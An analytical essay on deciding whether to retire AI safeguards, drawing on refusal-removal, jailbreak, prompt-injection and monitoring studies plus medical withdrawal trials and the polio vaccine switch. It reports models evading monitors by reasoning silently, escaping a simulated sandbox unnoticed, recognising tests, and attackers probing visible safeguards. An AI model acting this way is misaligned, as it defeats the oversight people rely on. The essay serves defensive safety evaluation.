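A classifier against biological weapons stops people from misusing a model's capabilities, so it has more to stop when the model is more capable. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, measured how much more. They tested two families of freely downloadable models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They removed the models' trained refusals, in one method by retraining each model on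 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Before and after the removal, they recorded how many dangerous requests each model complied with and how accurately it answered multiple-choice questions on related knowledge. They multiplied compliance by accuracy to get a rough score for how much dangerous help the model would provide. The safety gap is the difference between the scores before and after the removal.

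In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Guessing would get 25%. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most models to as much as 95%. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time without refusals, their scores (accuracy times compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With refusals intact, most models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so someone who tested only those versions might have concluded that bigger models were no more dangerous.

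The score is a crude proxy, since a model that can pass a multiple-choice test may still be poor at helping someone build a weapon. The study also covers only two families of models with fairly basic safeguards. But it found that refusals withhold more information when a model knows more, and that probably holds generally.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. In the paper's trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on chemistry questions relevant to weapons, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous chemistry requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would not have revealed this difference.

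Removing a model's refusals by retraining requires a copy of the model. People who can only send requests to a company's servers have to use jailbreaks, which often make the model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five leading models. The more capable the model, the less its answers suffered, so a successful jailbreak is more useful to an attacker with each generation.

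More capable models might compensate by being harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, compares models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3). There may be a slight benefit, but not enough to justify removing a safeguard.

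UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. Higher capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to converse with the model in an obscure language or code that the weaker system monitoring it cannot interpret.

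These results cover models released up to October 2025, and FAR.AI has since published newer ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field, such as chemistry or hacking. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every field tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. It attributes their resistance to more than a year of investment in layered defences, though four models are too few to rule out some contribution from capability. FAR.AI tested each model with its defences on, so Fable 5's result doesn't support removing any of them.

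The best evidence that capability does help comes from tests of agents. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a simulated shop that steers shopping agents away from the best purchase for their users. With little time to reason, GPT-5 and older models almost never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol made it 51.7% of the time. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. That is fast progress, but a shop could still mislead the best of these agents one time in ten. A confirmation step that protects users from manipulation as well as mistakes may therefore be far more useful than one would expect from an error rate of one in 50,000, which comes from ordinary use.

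A developer also can't assume that a model that is robust in a shop will be robust in other settings. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports how much ten models' scores fell when researchers disturbed the agents' interactions. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the overall trend was weak and not statistically significant. The models' rankings on the study's two benchmarks were almost unrelated, so a developer would have to measure robustness in the setting where it wants to remove the safeguard.

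One way to justify retiring a safeguard against misuse is to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even with every protection off. That argument is becoming harder to make. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 essay, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all stopped making it for biology within about three months. Instead, they said that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that safeguards would prevent it. For such models, the developer has to show that another safeguard would prevent the same misuse.

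### Monitors as a replacement

For an agent, that other safeguard is often a monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI agent watch another by reading the other's actions and written reasoning. In the running example, a monitor that caught 80% of errors would keep wrong actions at 4 a week without interrupting anybody. Claude Code's switch from user approval to a classifier was this kind of replacement.

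How well a monitor works depends on the model it is watching, a weakness that a locked door does not have. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. In UK AISI's pre-release tests of new models, many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

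凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, reports that, without writing anything down for a monitor to read, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes. It also describes a test in which researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

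The researchers tested under harsh conditions, using a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful. The findings matter less for accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake isn't trying to hide it.

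A company that replaced its confirmation step with a monitor would have to remeasure the monitor's catch rate for each new agent. If the rate fell from 80% to 40%, uncaught wrong actions would rise from 4 a week to 12, even though the new agent made no more errors than the old one.

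## List everything the safeguard does, including what nobody wrote down

A claim that a safeguard is no longer needed applies only to the harm named in the claim, but most safeguards do other useful things. A latent function is protection that a safeguard provides beyond its stated purpose. For example, Google's filters also gave developers a rating for every answer, which they lost when the default became "Off". A developer who doesn't look for latent functions could be right about the named harm and still lose a protection it didn't know it had by removing the safeguard.

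### How to find latent functions

The incident that led to the safeguard is a good place to start. Suppose the company in the running example added its confirmation step after an agent deleted a customer's database, and its documentation describes the step as a check on mistaken deletions. The old incident report might show that the agent was following an instruction somebody had planted in a support ticket, and that engineers needed two days to work out what had happened because no system recorded who had approved the deletion. In that case, the step also defended against planted instructions and kept a record of approvals.

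Engineers should also trace every system that uses the safeguard's output. A team that looks for stolen accounts might watch for customers who suddenly reject a lot of actions, and another team might use the rejected actions to train the next model. Searching the code and access logs will find most of these connections, but it will miss people who use the output outside those systems, such as a manager who reads the weekly totals in an email.

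Reading what the safeguard blocks shows what it does in practice. In the running example, people stop about 16 wrong actions a week, so the company could read three months' worth, about 200, and note why somebody rejected each one. It should also read the rejections of actions that weren't wrong. For example, a manager may have refused a correctly handled payment because the customer had just cancelled the order. Two hundred cases will reveal a common function but can miss a rare one. If 1% of rejections serve an unusual purpose, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing none, so reviewers should also pick out the cases with the most at stake.

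Some of a safeguard's functions leave no trace in software. To find them, the company can announce that it is thinking of removing the safeguard and ask who would notice. A hospital might reply that it has promised its auditors that a person approves every deletion of patient records. If nobody replies, that is only weak evidence that nobody depends on the safeguard, because people often don't know that a safeguard is protecting them.

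Finally, engineers can switch off the safeguard in a test copy of the system that cannot touch real data or money, then run recorded work through it. Anthropic's engineer learned in much the same way what the planner contributed to the game-building harness. A test copy reveals only the problems that the recorded work triggers, and real attackers aren't trying to break it. But it is the only one of these checks that shows how the system behaves without the safeguard. Doctors can't make a test copy of a patient, and a British heart trial showed how misleading measurements taken during treatment can be.

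### TRED-HF: patients who passed every test

In dilated cardiomyopathy, the heart's main pumping chamber stretches and weakens. Drugs often make the heart look normal again, and many patients then ask whether they can stop taking them. *Withdrawal of pharmacological treatment for heart failure* (Halliday, Wassall and colleagues, 2019) reports TRED-HF, the first randomised trial of stopping.

The 51 people in the trial met the usual standards for a recovered heart. None had symptoms of heart failure, and their hearts' main pumping chambers were a normal size. Their median ejection fraction, the share of blood that chamber pumps out with each beat, had risen from 25% at diagnosis to 60%. Their blood contained little NT-proBNP, a substance that rises when the heart is under strain. Half had maintained a normal ejection fraction for at least two years.

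The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to stop their drugs and 26 to continue. They withdrew the drugs in steps over up to 16 weeks, reviewed each patient every two weeks, and restarted treatment as soon as anyone met the criteria for relapse. Within six months, 11 of the 25 (44%) had relapsed, compared with none of the 26. Then 25 of the 26 also tried stopping, and nine relapsed within six months.

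Few of these 20 people had obvious symptoms. One developed swelling and two became short of breath on moderate exertion, but scans and blood tests revealed most of the relapses. Nobody died or needed emergency hospital care for heart failure. The researchers attribute this to catching the decline early. At the next check-up after restarting treatment, 17 of the 20 again had an ejection fraction above 50%.

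Even in people who did not relapse, ejection fraction fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Dowsing, Dehbi and colleagues (2025), in *HER-SAFE study design*, note that further analysis of the scans found a rapid increase in heart muscle mass even in these patients. The 44% relapse rate therefore understates how many patients the drugs were helping.

Ejection fraction and chamber size, which doctors had used to judge that these hearts had recovered, predicted relapse poorly. The number of drugs a patient had been taking predicted it better. Five of the 26 people on one or two heart-failure drugs relapsed, compared with 15 of the 24 on three or four. This was an exploratory result in a small trial, but it makes sense, because ejection fraction reflected the combined effect of the heart and the drugs, while the number of drugs gave some idea of how much help the heart was getting. For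 the same reason, a developer can learn more about whether a safeguard is still needed from how often it has to act than from how rarely harm gets past it.

Halliday, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in clinical and imaging variables during withdrawal of heart failure therapy*, found that NT-proBNP, a blood marker that normally rises as heart failure worsens, fell just after patients stopped taking beta-blockers, probably because those drugs raise it. It tended to rise only months later, after scans had already shown the heart pumping less well. Seven of the 20 patients who relapsed had lower levels at relapse than at the start. A clinic that relied on this blood test could have concluded that some relapsing patients were improving.

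*Long‐term follow‐up of the TRED‐HF trial* (Cheng, Hammersley and colleagues, 2024) reports that 33 of the same 51 people (65%) relapsed over a median follow-up of six years. The researchers had advised everyone to restart treatment after the trial, and most did, usually at lower doses than before, so this isn't the relapse rate for people who stay off treatment. There was no longer a comparison group, and some of these hearts would probably have worsened anyway. Two of the 33 had never stopped their drugs in the trial. Five people stayed off treatment throughout and remained well. They may have been cured, but doctors have no reliable test to identify such people in advance.

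*Your Heart Function Has Normalized* (Kasiakogias, Ragavan and Halliday, 2023) distinguishes remission, in which the measurements are normal, from permanent recovery, in which no hidden disease activity remains. Doctors would expect a good result during treatment in either case, so they can't use it to determine whether the disease is cured or only suppressed.

### When the cause has ended

Some heart damage has a temporary cause. About 15% to 20% of breast cancers have too much of a protein called HER2. Drugs that target HER2, such as Herceptin, greatly improve survival but can weaken the heart, because the protein also helps heart muscle cope with stress. A course of these drugs for early breast cancer lasts a year. Most hearts recover, but doctors have often advised the women to keep taking heart medication for life.

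Dowsing and colleagues designed the HER-SAFE trial to find out whether these women could stop their heart medication. Participants had to have finished HER2 treatment, have no heart-failure symptoms, and have kept an ejection fraction above 50% for six months. The NT-proBNP limit was half that in TRED-HF. The trial excluded women with a high cardiovascular risk, another heart-muscle disease, or a separate reason to stay on the drugs. The stopping group came off their medication in steps over up to 16 weeks, as in TRED-HF, and everyone had MRI scans at the start, six months and 12 months. Before the trial, the researchers discussed the risk with patients and considered a relapse rate of 10% acceptable if doctors monitored patients closely.

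The team presented its results in August 2026. According to the British Heart Foundation's *Breast cancer survivors could avoid lifelong heart medication, study suggests*, heart function declined in one of the 46 women who stopped and in none of the 44 who continued. The affected woman had no symptoms, but an MRI scan at 12 months found the decline, and her heart improved when she restarted treatment. One in 46 is about 2%, but with a group this small, the true rate could be around 10%. The researchers plan to follow the women for another five years, which matters because 13 people in TRED-HF relapsed for the first time after the trial had ended.

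The removal of the cause is a good explanation for the gap between 2% and 44%, but the TRED-HF patients had also been much sicker. Nearly two thirds had previously been in hospital with heart failure, and 22% carried a gene variant linked to the disease. Routine scans often catch HER2-related heart weakness while it is still mild. Comparing the two trials can't show how much of the gap comes from removing the cause and how much from the milder damage.

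Another trial offers some support for the first explanation. Segan, Kistler and colleagues (2025), in *Withdrawal of heart failure therapy after atrial fibrillation rhythm control*, studied 60 people whose hearts had weakened because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Their ejection fractions had once been below 40%, which is more than mild damage. Doctors had since corrected the rhythm, which had stayed normal for at least six months. The researchers excluded anyone whose scan showed scarring of the pumping chamber. Six months after stopping heart-failure drugs, 90% of patients still had an ejection fraction of at least 50%, compared with 100% of those who continued. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial this small could easily miss a real difference.

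Dealing with the obvious cause may not be enough. Kasiakogias and colleagues explain that alcohol or chemotherapy sometimes damages a heart that was already vulnerable for genetic reasons. In TRED-HF, eight of the people who stopped treatment had a potentially reversible cause, such as past heavy drinking, and three of those eight relapsed. Heart damage from HER2 drugs can persist after treatment, according to *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*.

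A developer who wants to retire a safeguard should therefore ask whether the cause of the harm is gone or the safeguard is still preventing the harm. Anthropic's context resets made up for a habit that Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked, so the cause was largely gone. But a new model doesn't change whether people want to build a biological weapon, so an absence of incidents while a classifier is running is not evidence that the cause is gone.

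### What the confirmation step does

The confirmation step in the running example has at least five functions. The company's claim about the new model's error rate covers only the first row of this table.

| Function | Does a better model replace it? | What else could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the agent's mistakes | Mostly, if the model makes few mistakes when nobody is checking | A monitor, or confirmation for unusual actions only |
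| Stopping planted instructions | Partly, because attackers will keep trying | Limits on what the agent may do after reading outside text |
| Leaving a log of who approved what | No | An automatic log, though it cannot show that a person agreed |
| Giving people time to object | No | A delay, or a period in which people can undo the action |
| Supplying data on errors | No | Checks on a sample of completed actions |

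A planted instruction is text that an attacker puts in a web page, email or file, hoping the agent will obey it. A better model may obey fewer of these instructions, but its error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of whether it does. Attackers cause this problem, and they will still be there after the upgrade.

Even a model that never made a mistake would not replace the log or the time to object. An auditor may need to know which employee approved a payment. A customer may change her mind an hour after requesting a deletion and want to stop it. Both functions are fairly easy to keep in another form. Software can record every action, and the company can hold deleted files for a week before erasing them, which would also make some mistakes reversible.

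The data on errors are harder to replace. People now review a million actions a week and find about 16 of the roughly 20 errors, which lets the company check whether the model is still as good as it thought. Suppose the company removed this step and had reviewers check a random 1% of completed actions instead. If they still caught 80% of the errors they saw, they would find about one every six weeks. If the error rate tripled, they would find about one every two weeks, and the company might need months to be confident that anything had changed. It would do better to have them check the 5% of actions that are unusually large or unfamiliar, which contain 15 of the 20 weekly errors. They would then find about 12 errors a week, and occasionally another from a small random sample of the rest.

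The company also needs to find out how well the step performs each function. If customers are as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers, the step may stop few planted instructions, and having time to object won't help people who click "approve" without reading. The log would be complete, but it would record only that somebody clicked. A function that the step performs this badly is a weak reason to keep it, though the company may still need to provide that protection another way.

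### Testing a model with its safeguards on

A model that passes its tests with every safeguard running is like a TRED-HF patient on the day of enrolment. Suppose the company counts only the new model's wrong actions that reach customers while the confirmation step is on. It finds four in a million and concludes that the model errs once in 250,000 actions. The true rate is one in 50,000, because the step caught another 16 in the same million. The claim from the previous section depends on the true rate, so the company has to count the wrong actions the model attempts before anybody intervenes.

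The figures could even look better after removal, as the NT-proBNP results did. If most of the errors on the company's dashboard come from rejected actions, recorded errors will drop as soon as nobody can reject anything, while the number of wrong actions carried out will rise from 4 a week to 20. Before removing the step, the company needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on it.

Another latent function is backing up a different safeguard. Suppose the company runs the confirmation step and a monitor, and each independently catches 80% of wrong actions. Of the 20 wrong actions attempted each week, fewer than one gets through on average.

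| Safeguards running | Wrong actions carried out per week |
|---|---|
| Step and monitor | 0.8 |
| Step only | 4 |
| Monitor only | 4 |
| Neither | 20 |

Removing either safeguard alone adds 3.2 wrong actions a week, but removing both would add 19.2. An engineer who tested them only separately might expect 6.4, a third of the true number, and decide that both were dispensable. To measure the combined effect, the company has to test its system with each safeguard off in turn and then with both off.

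A model's behaviour may also depend on being told about a safeguard. If an agent's instructions state that a person will confirm every deletion, it might propose deletions it would otherwise have asked about first. Engineers who turn off the confirmation step in a test copy should also remove that line from the instructions, or they will be testing an agent that has still been told someone will check its work.

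## Estimate what the safeguard is worth against people trying to cause harm

Of the confirmation step's five functions, stopping planted instructions is probably the hardest to value. Its benefit is adversarial-only, meaning it appears only when someone is trying to cause harm. When nobody is attacking, such a safeguard just takes up people's time and blocks harmless work, so a company that judges it by ordinary traffic will nearly always want to remove it.

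### Why ordinary traffic shows the cost but not the benefit

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the company's agents come across 200 planted instructions a week. The new model follows 2% of them, which adds four harmful actions to the million irreversible ones it attempts. Somebody who reviewed a random 10,000 of those actions would have only about a 4% chance of finding one caused by an attacker. The same sample would contain 10,000 interruptions to customers.

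The company could count every attack instead of sampling, but a count made while the step is running will probably underestimate the attacks it would face without the step. Attackers who know that a person checks each action may not bother, and others will attack a competitor whose agent has no such check. If the company removes the step, it becomes one of the easier targets, and both groups have a reason to attack it.

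Extra attempts would take attackers very little effort. Anthropic explains in its system card for Fable 5.1 that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Attempts could rise tenfold if one person used a longer mailing list.

The number of attacks might also stay the same, since someone who sends the same text to everybody may never notice that one company has dropped a safeguard. In the four withdrawals described earlier, the developers didn't report how many attacks they saw before and after, so anyone making this estimate has to assume how large the increase would be.

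### Putting numbers on the harm

A simple estimate multiplies four things together:

Expected harm = attempts × chance the model gives way × chance the remaining safeguards miss it × severity

Suppose the confirmation step stops 90% of the planted instructions that the model follows. We can leave severity aside for now and use the first three terms to calculate the number of successful attacks.

| Arrangement | Planted instructions per week | Followed by the model | Carried out |
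|---|---|---|---|
| With the step | 200 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Without the step, attempts unchanged | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Without the step, attempts up tenfold | 2,000 | 40 | 40 |

Forty successful attacks a week would be twice the model's 20 honest mistakes. The company claimed that removing the step would let through at most 16 more wrong actions a week. With attacks included, the increase is about 20 if the number of attempts stays the same and about 56 if it rises tenfold.

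Attacks are also likely to do more damage than accidents, because an attacker picks the most valuable action available. Suppose an average mistake costs $1,000, a successful attack costs $10,000, and an hour of a customer's time is worth $40. Customers spend 1,400 hours a week on confirmations, so their time costs $56,000. If we count only honest mistakes, removing the confirmations adds $16,000 of harm a week, and the company should clearly go ahead. If we include attacks and the number of attempts stays the same, the added harm is $52,000, and the savings barely exceed it. If attempts rise tenfold, the added harm is $412,000.

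Nobody can know in advance how much attempts will increase, so it is more useful to work out how large an increase would change the decision. Here a 10% rise would cancel the saving, so the company should keep the step or find another defence against planted instructions before removing it. If it would take a 500-fold rise, the company could remove the step without a precise forecast.

This calculation is much less useful for a classifier against biological weapons. The attempts that matter may be very few and their severity enormous, so a small error in either of the two probabilities could outweigh everything else. A developer can still use the formula to see which assumption its decision depends on, but it shouldn't treat the product as a measurement.

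The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on how many times the attacker can try. Gray Swan ran planted-instruction attacks against several models, and Anthropic published the results. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Against Fable 5, they succeeded 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5% of the time. Against most leading models from other companies, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time within fifteen attempts. A company that measured one attempt per attacker and then faced people who kept trying could underestimate attackers' success rate by a factor of ten. However, attackers also risk getting caught with each attempt.

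### Attack tests with and without the safeguard

A company can measure two of the four terms directly by hiring people to attack its system. It needs to test the system both with and without the safeguard, because the difference between the results is what the safeguard contributes. The testers should be experts, spend the same number of hours on each test, and earn more when they succeed. Testers on a flat fee can stop after a few failures, and a developer who wants to retire the safeguard has little reason to press them to continue.

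*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, shows what such a test might cost. Seven experts, recruited through a specialist company, spent 144 hours in total at a cost of about $20,000, which is less than the cost of three days of confirmations in the running example. They could try each attack with or without the defence and see how the agent responded. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 succeeded against at least one model in one arrangement or the other. Because the experts could choose which arrangement to attack, a company that borrowed the design should also fix the hours spent on each.

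In their tests with automated attackers, the researchers separated attacks carried over to the defended system from attacks optimised against it. The same distinction matters when a company removes a safeguard. The attacks in its logs were attempts to get past the safeguard, so they may not be the best attacks on a system without it. Testers therefore need to develop new attacks both for the system with the safeguard and for the system without it. They also learn as they go, so half of them should start with the safeguard on and half with it off.

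Replaying a fixed list of known attacks takes less effort but can be badly misleading. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported in July that a new classifier on Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak, which had prompted US export controls, in over 99% of cases. That result gives little evidence of how well the classifier would block the next jailbreak. Anthropic warns that models can do well against established attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. For cybersecurity, it uses an automated attacker that can make 400 calls to the model, finds out when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. For planted instructions, it runs its tests with and without the probes designed to detect them.

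Tests with a safeguard turned off can give a developer good reason to remove it. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes attacks on web-browsing agents with different amounts of safety instruction in the system prompt. It reports that on multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 followed none of the planted instructions in 140 episodes. They also resisted with a bare system prompt, so the resistance seems to come from training. The paper also cites Anthropic's browser tests, in which attacks succeeded 49.36% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6.

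A developer could reasonably conclude from these large improvements that some old prompt instructions no longer do much. But zero successes in 140 episodes is consistent with a true success rate of about 2%, the rate in the running example. At 2,000 attempts a week, that would still mean 40 harmful actions. Some of the tests also reproduced techniques that other researchers had already published, so they are weaker evidence about new techniques.

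A comparison of capabilities can be mistaken for a test of how well a safeguard resists attack. Anthropic reports that, with safeguards off, the model underneath Fable 5 produced working exploits in 88.4% of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable's cybersecurity classifiers fire, did so in 8.8%. On a different benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. Together, these results suggest that the classifiers withhold a great deal of capability from people who ask openly. But the benchmark tasks weren't disguised, so the results don't show how much the classifiers withhold from someone trying to get around them.

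The confirmation step is also harder to test because its success depends on the customers. The company would have to mix dangerous actions in with ordinary ones and measure how many of the dangerous ones people reject, as Anthropic did with paid testers. Those testers rejected 13.6%, far below the 90% assumed here. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so even a careful test may make the model look better than it is.

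### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits

An attacker who can see when a safeguard fires can keep adjusting a request until it gets through. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to prevent this by hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards from users, but abandoned the idea within two days.

The safeguard applied to work on building frontier language models, such as setting up the infrastructure that trains them. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent protections. Anthropic told users when its other classifiers had passed a request to a weaker model, but this safeguard would make Fable 5 itself less effective without telling them. Anthropic disclosed the plan in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

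Many researchers were furious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back. Critics also feared the limits would obstruct academic work, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

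Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so users would know when their requests were flagged and sent to Opus 4.8. It explained that "visible safeguards can be probed" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Attackers get no feedback from a hidden safeguard, so it can target a narrow set of requests. Anthropic warned that the visible version would have to block more harmless requests while Anthropic improved its classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this kind of restriction altogether.

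Anthropic's technical argument is plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz also argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a visible downgrade lets everyone find out what the classifier catches, which makes evasion much easier. But he thought hiding the downgrade was still wrong, because people who had never triggered it would wonder whether Anthropic had weakened their answers. He thought a visible safeguard would do less damage even if it affected ten times as many requests.

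Mowshowitz seems right about this. A user who got a poor answer from Fable 5 couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered, so the 0.03% figure left out most of the harm to users. The benefit was even less clear. Anthropic didn't estimate how much dangerous development the hidden limits would prevent, or how much broader visible limits would need to be. Outsiders can agree that secrecy helps a safeguard resist attack, but without those figures they can't tell whether it helped enough to matter.

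### The polio vaccine switch

In 2016, health authorities around the world removed type 2 virus from the oral polio vaccine, which had covered all three types of polio, because including it seemed to do more harm than good. The vaccine contains live but weakened virus, which can spread where few people are immune and occasionally regain its ability to paralyse. Nobody had identified a case of wild type 2 polio since 1999. But type 2 accounted for more than 97% of the 686 cases of paralysis caused by circulating vaccine-derived viruses since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015).

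Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the vaccine with one that left out type 2. Countries also had to introduce at least one dose of an injected vaccine, which contains no live virus, mainly to limit paralysis if type 2 came back. In an early assessment, Roland Sutter of the World Health Organization called the change a major achievement (Sutter, in *Study shows “the switch” was a success*). For two years, only four countries had outbreaks.

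Sutter later co-wrote the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which concluded that "the switch was a failure". It reports that vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries over the eight years after the switch. There had been 318 cases in 15 countries from January 2010 until the switch, so the yearly rate rose about eightfold. The virus infected or reinfected 53 countries, and the eradication programme spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks.

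The switch did prevent some harm. The old vaccine directly paralysed around 200 to 400 people a year, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's page *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38% of such cases to type 2. Removing type 2 may therefore have prevented as many as 1,200 cases over eight years. At their earlier rate, outbreaks would have caused about 400 cases in that time, around 2,900 fewer than they did. The comparison is rough, because outbreaks might have become more common even without the switch, but the switch seems to have done considerably more harm than good.

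Planners had expected outbreaks after the switch, but forecasts had the number falling towards zero within four years, on the assumption that health workers would control each outbreak quickly (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020), in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*). Pakistan and Syria stopped their early outbreaks, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not, and the virus spread from there to neighbouring countries. In terms of the formula above, the planners were too optimistic about the remaining safeguards.

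They also had little time to correct the mistake. Immunity from the old vaccine protected many people at first, but each year more children were born without it. Type 2 paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, so it could spread far before anybody noticed. Cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth. Health workers then had to fight the outbreaks with a live type 2 vaccine, which started new outbreaks. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of the 26 strains that emerged after the switch came from vaccine used inside the country.

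An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a monitor will catch whatever a retired filter used to stop. But the gradual rise in polio cases is a poor guide to how quickly misuse would grow. Unlike a virus, which spreads wherever people lack immunity, attackers can read the announcement that the filter is gone. They can all arrive on the first day and target the customers with the most to lose, or wait until the company has stopped paying attention.

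Some of the differences favour the developer. Attackers, unlike a virus, can lose interest or go elsewhere when an attack becomes too much trouble. A developer can also usually switch a classifier back on within hours, whereas the polio programme's remedy helped to spread the problem.

### When a safeguard burdens only honest users

There is a good argument for removing safeguards that attackers can easily get past, since everyone else still has to put up with the delays and refusals. Some safeguards are this weak. In tests on a small open model, a warning instruction reduced an attacker's estimated chance of success within ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%, according to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026).

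The confirmation step could be nearly as weak. If customers rejected only 13.6% of planted instructions, about 3.5 of the four attacks each week would still succeed. Customers would be spending 1,400 hours a week to prevent roughly one attack every two weeks. Attackers who knew this would have little reason to stay away, so removing the step probably wouldn't attract many more.

Still, a safeguard that experts can beat may stop many other people. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), 73.2% of attacks succeeded against agents with no defences. Adding a content filter reduced this to 41.0%, then adding clearer boundaries between instructions and data reduced it to 23.4%, and the full set of defences reduced it to 8.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked were sophisticated. If crude attacks are common and do real damage, stopping them is worthwhile even when an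 expert can get through.

An average success rate can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose crude attacks make up 95% of the planted instructions that the model follows, and the safeguard stops 95% of the crude attacks but none of the skilled ones. It would stop about 90% overall. But if the skilled attackers were after payroll accounts and the crude ones wanted gift cards, the safeguard would prevent very little of the loss.

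A company should make the estimate separately for each kind of attacker, because who matters most depends on the harm. Unskilled attackers may do most of the damage in petty fraud, while a few capable people matter far more for biological weapons. If testers at every relevant skill level succeed about as often with the safeguard on as with it off, it inconveniences honest users for no benefit, and the company should retire it or replace it with one that works.

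## Test the removal: random assignment, a margin set in advance, and enough cases

The company's estimates so far rest on assumptions about how often the model makes mistakes, how often people catch them and how many attackers there are. The company can replace some of these assumptions with measurements by switching the safeguard off for a randomly chosen part of its real traffic and counting the harm with and without it. Medical researchers have worked out how to run such tests, and have argued at length about how to interpret the results.

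### Switching the safeguard off at random

If the company let customers turn off the confirmation step themselves, hospitals might keep it while hobbyists dropped it. Any difference in harm would then reflect differences between the customers as well as the effect of the step. Randomly assigning each customer to keep or lose the step makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured.

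*Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* describes how researchers can use a randomised withdrawal trial to find out whether patients still need a drug. Everyone takes the drug for a set period. The researchers then randomly assign the patients who do well on it to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors who is getting which, and compare how the two groups fare.

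This design is useful when researchers cannot justify leaving sick people untreated from the start. When researchers tested etanercept in children with arthritis, doctors already had an effective drug, methotrexate. Every child in the trial therefore received etanercept first, and a child who had a mild or moderate flare after the switch could restart it, according to *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval*.

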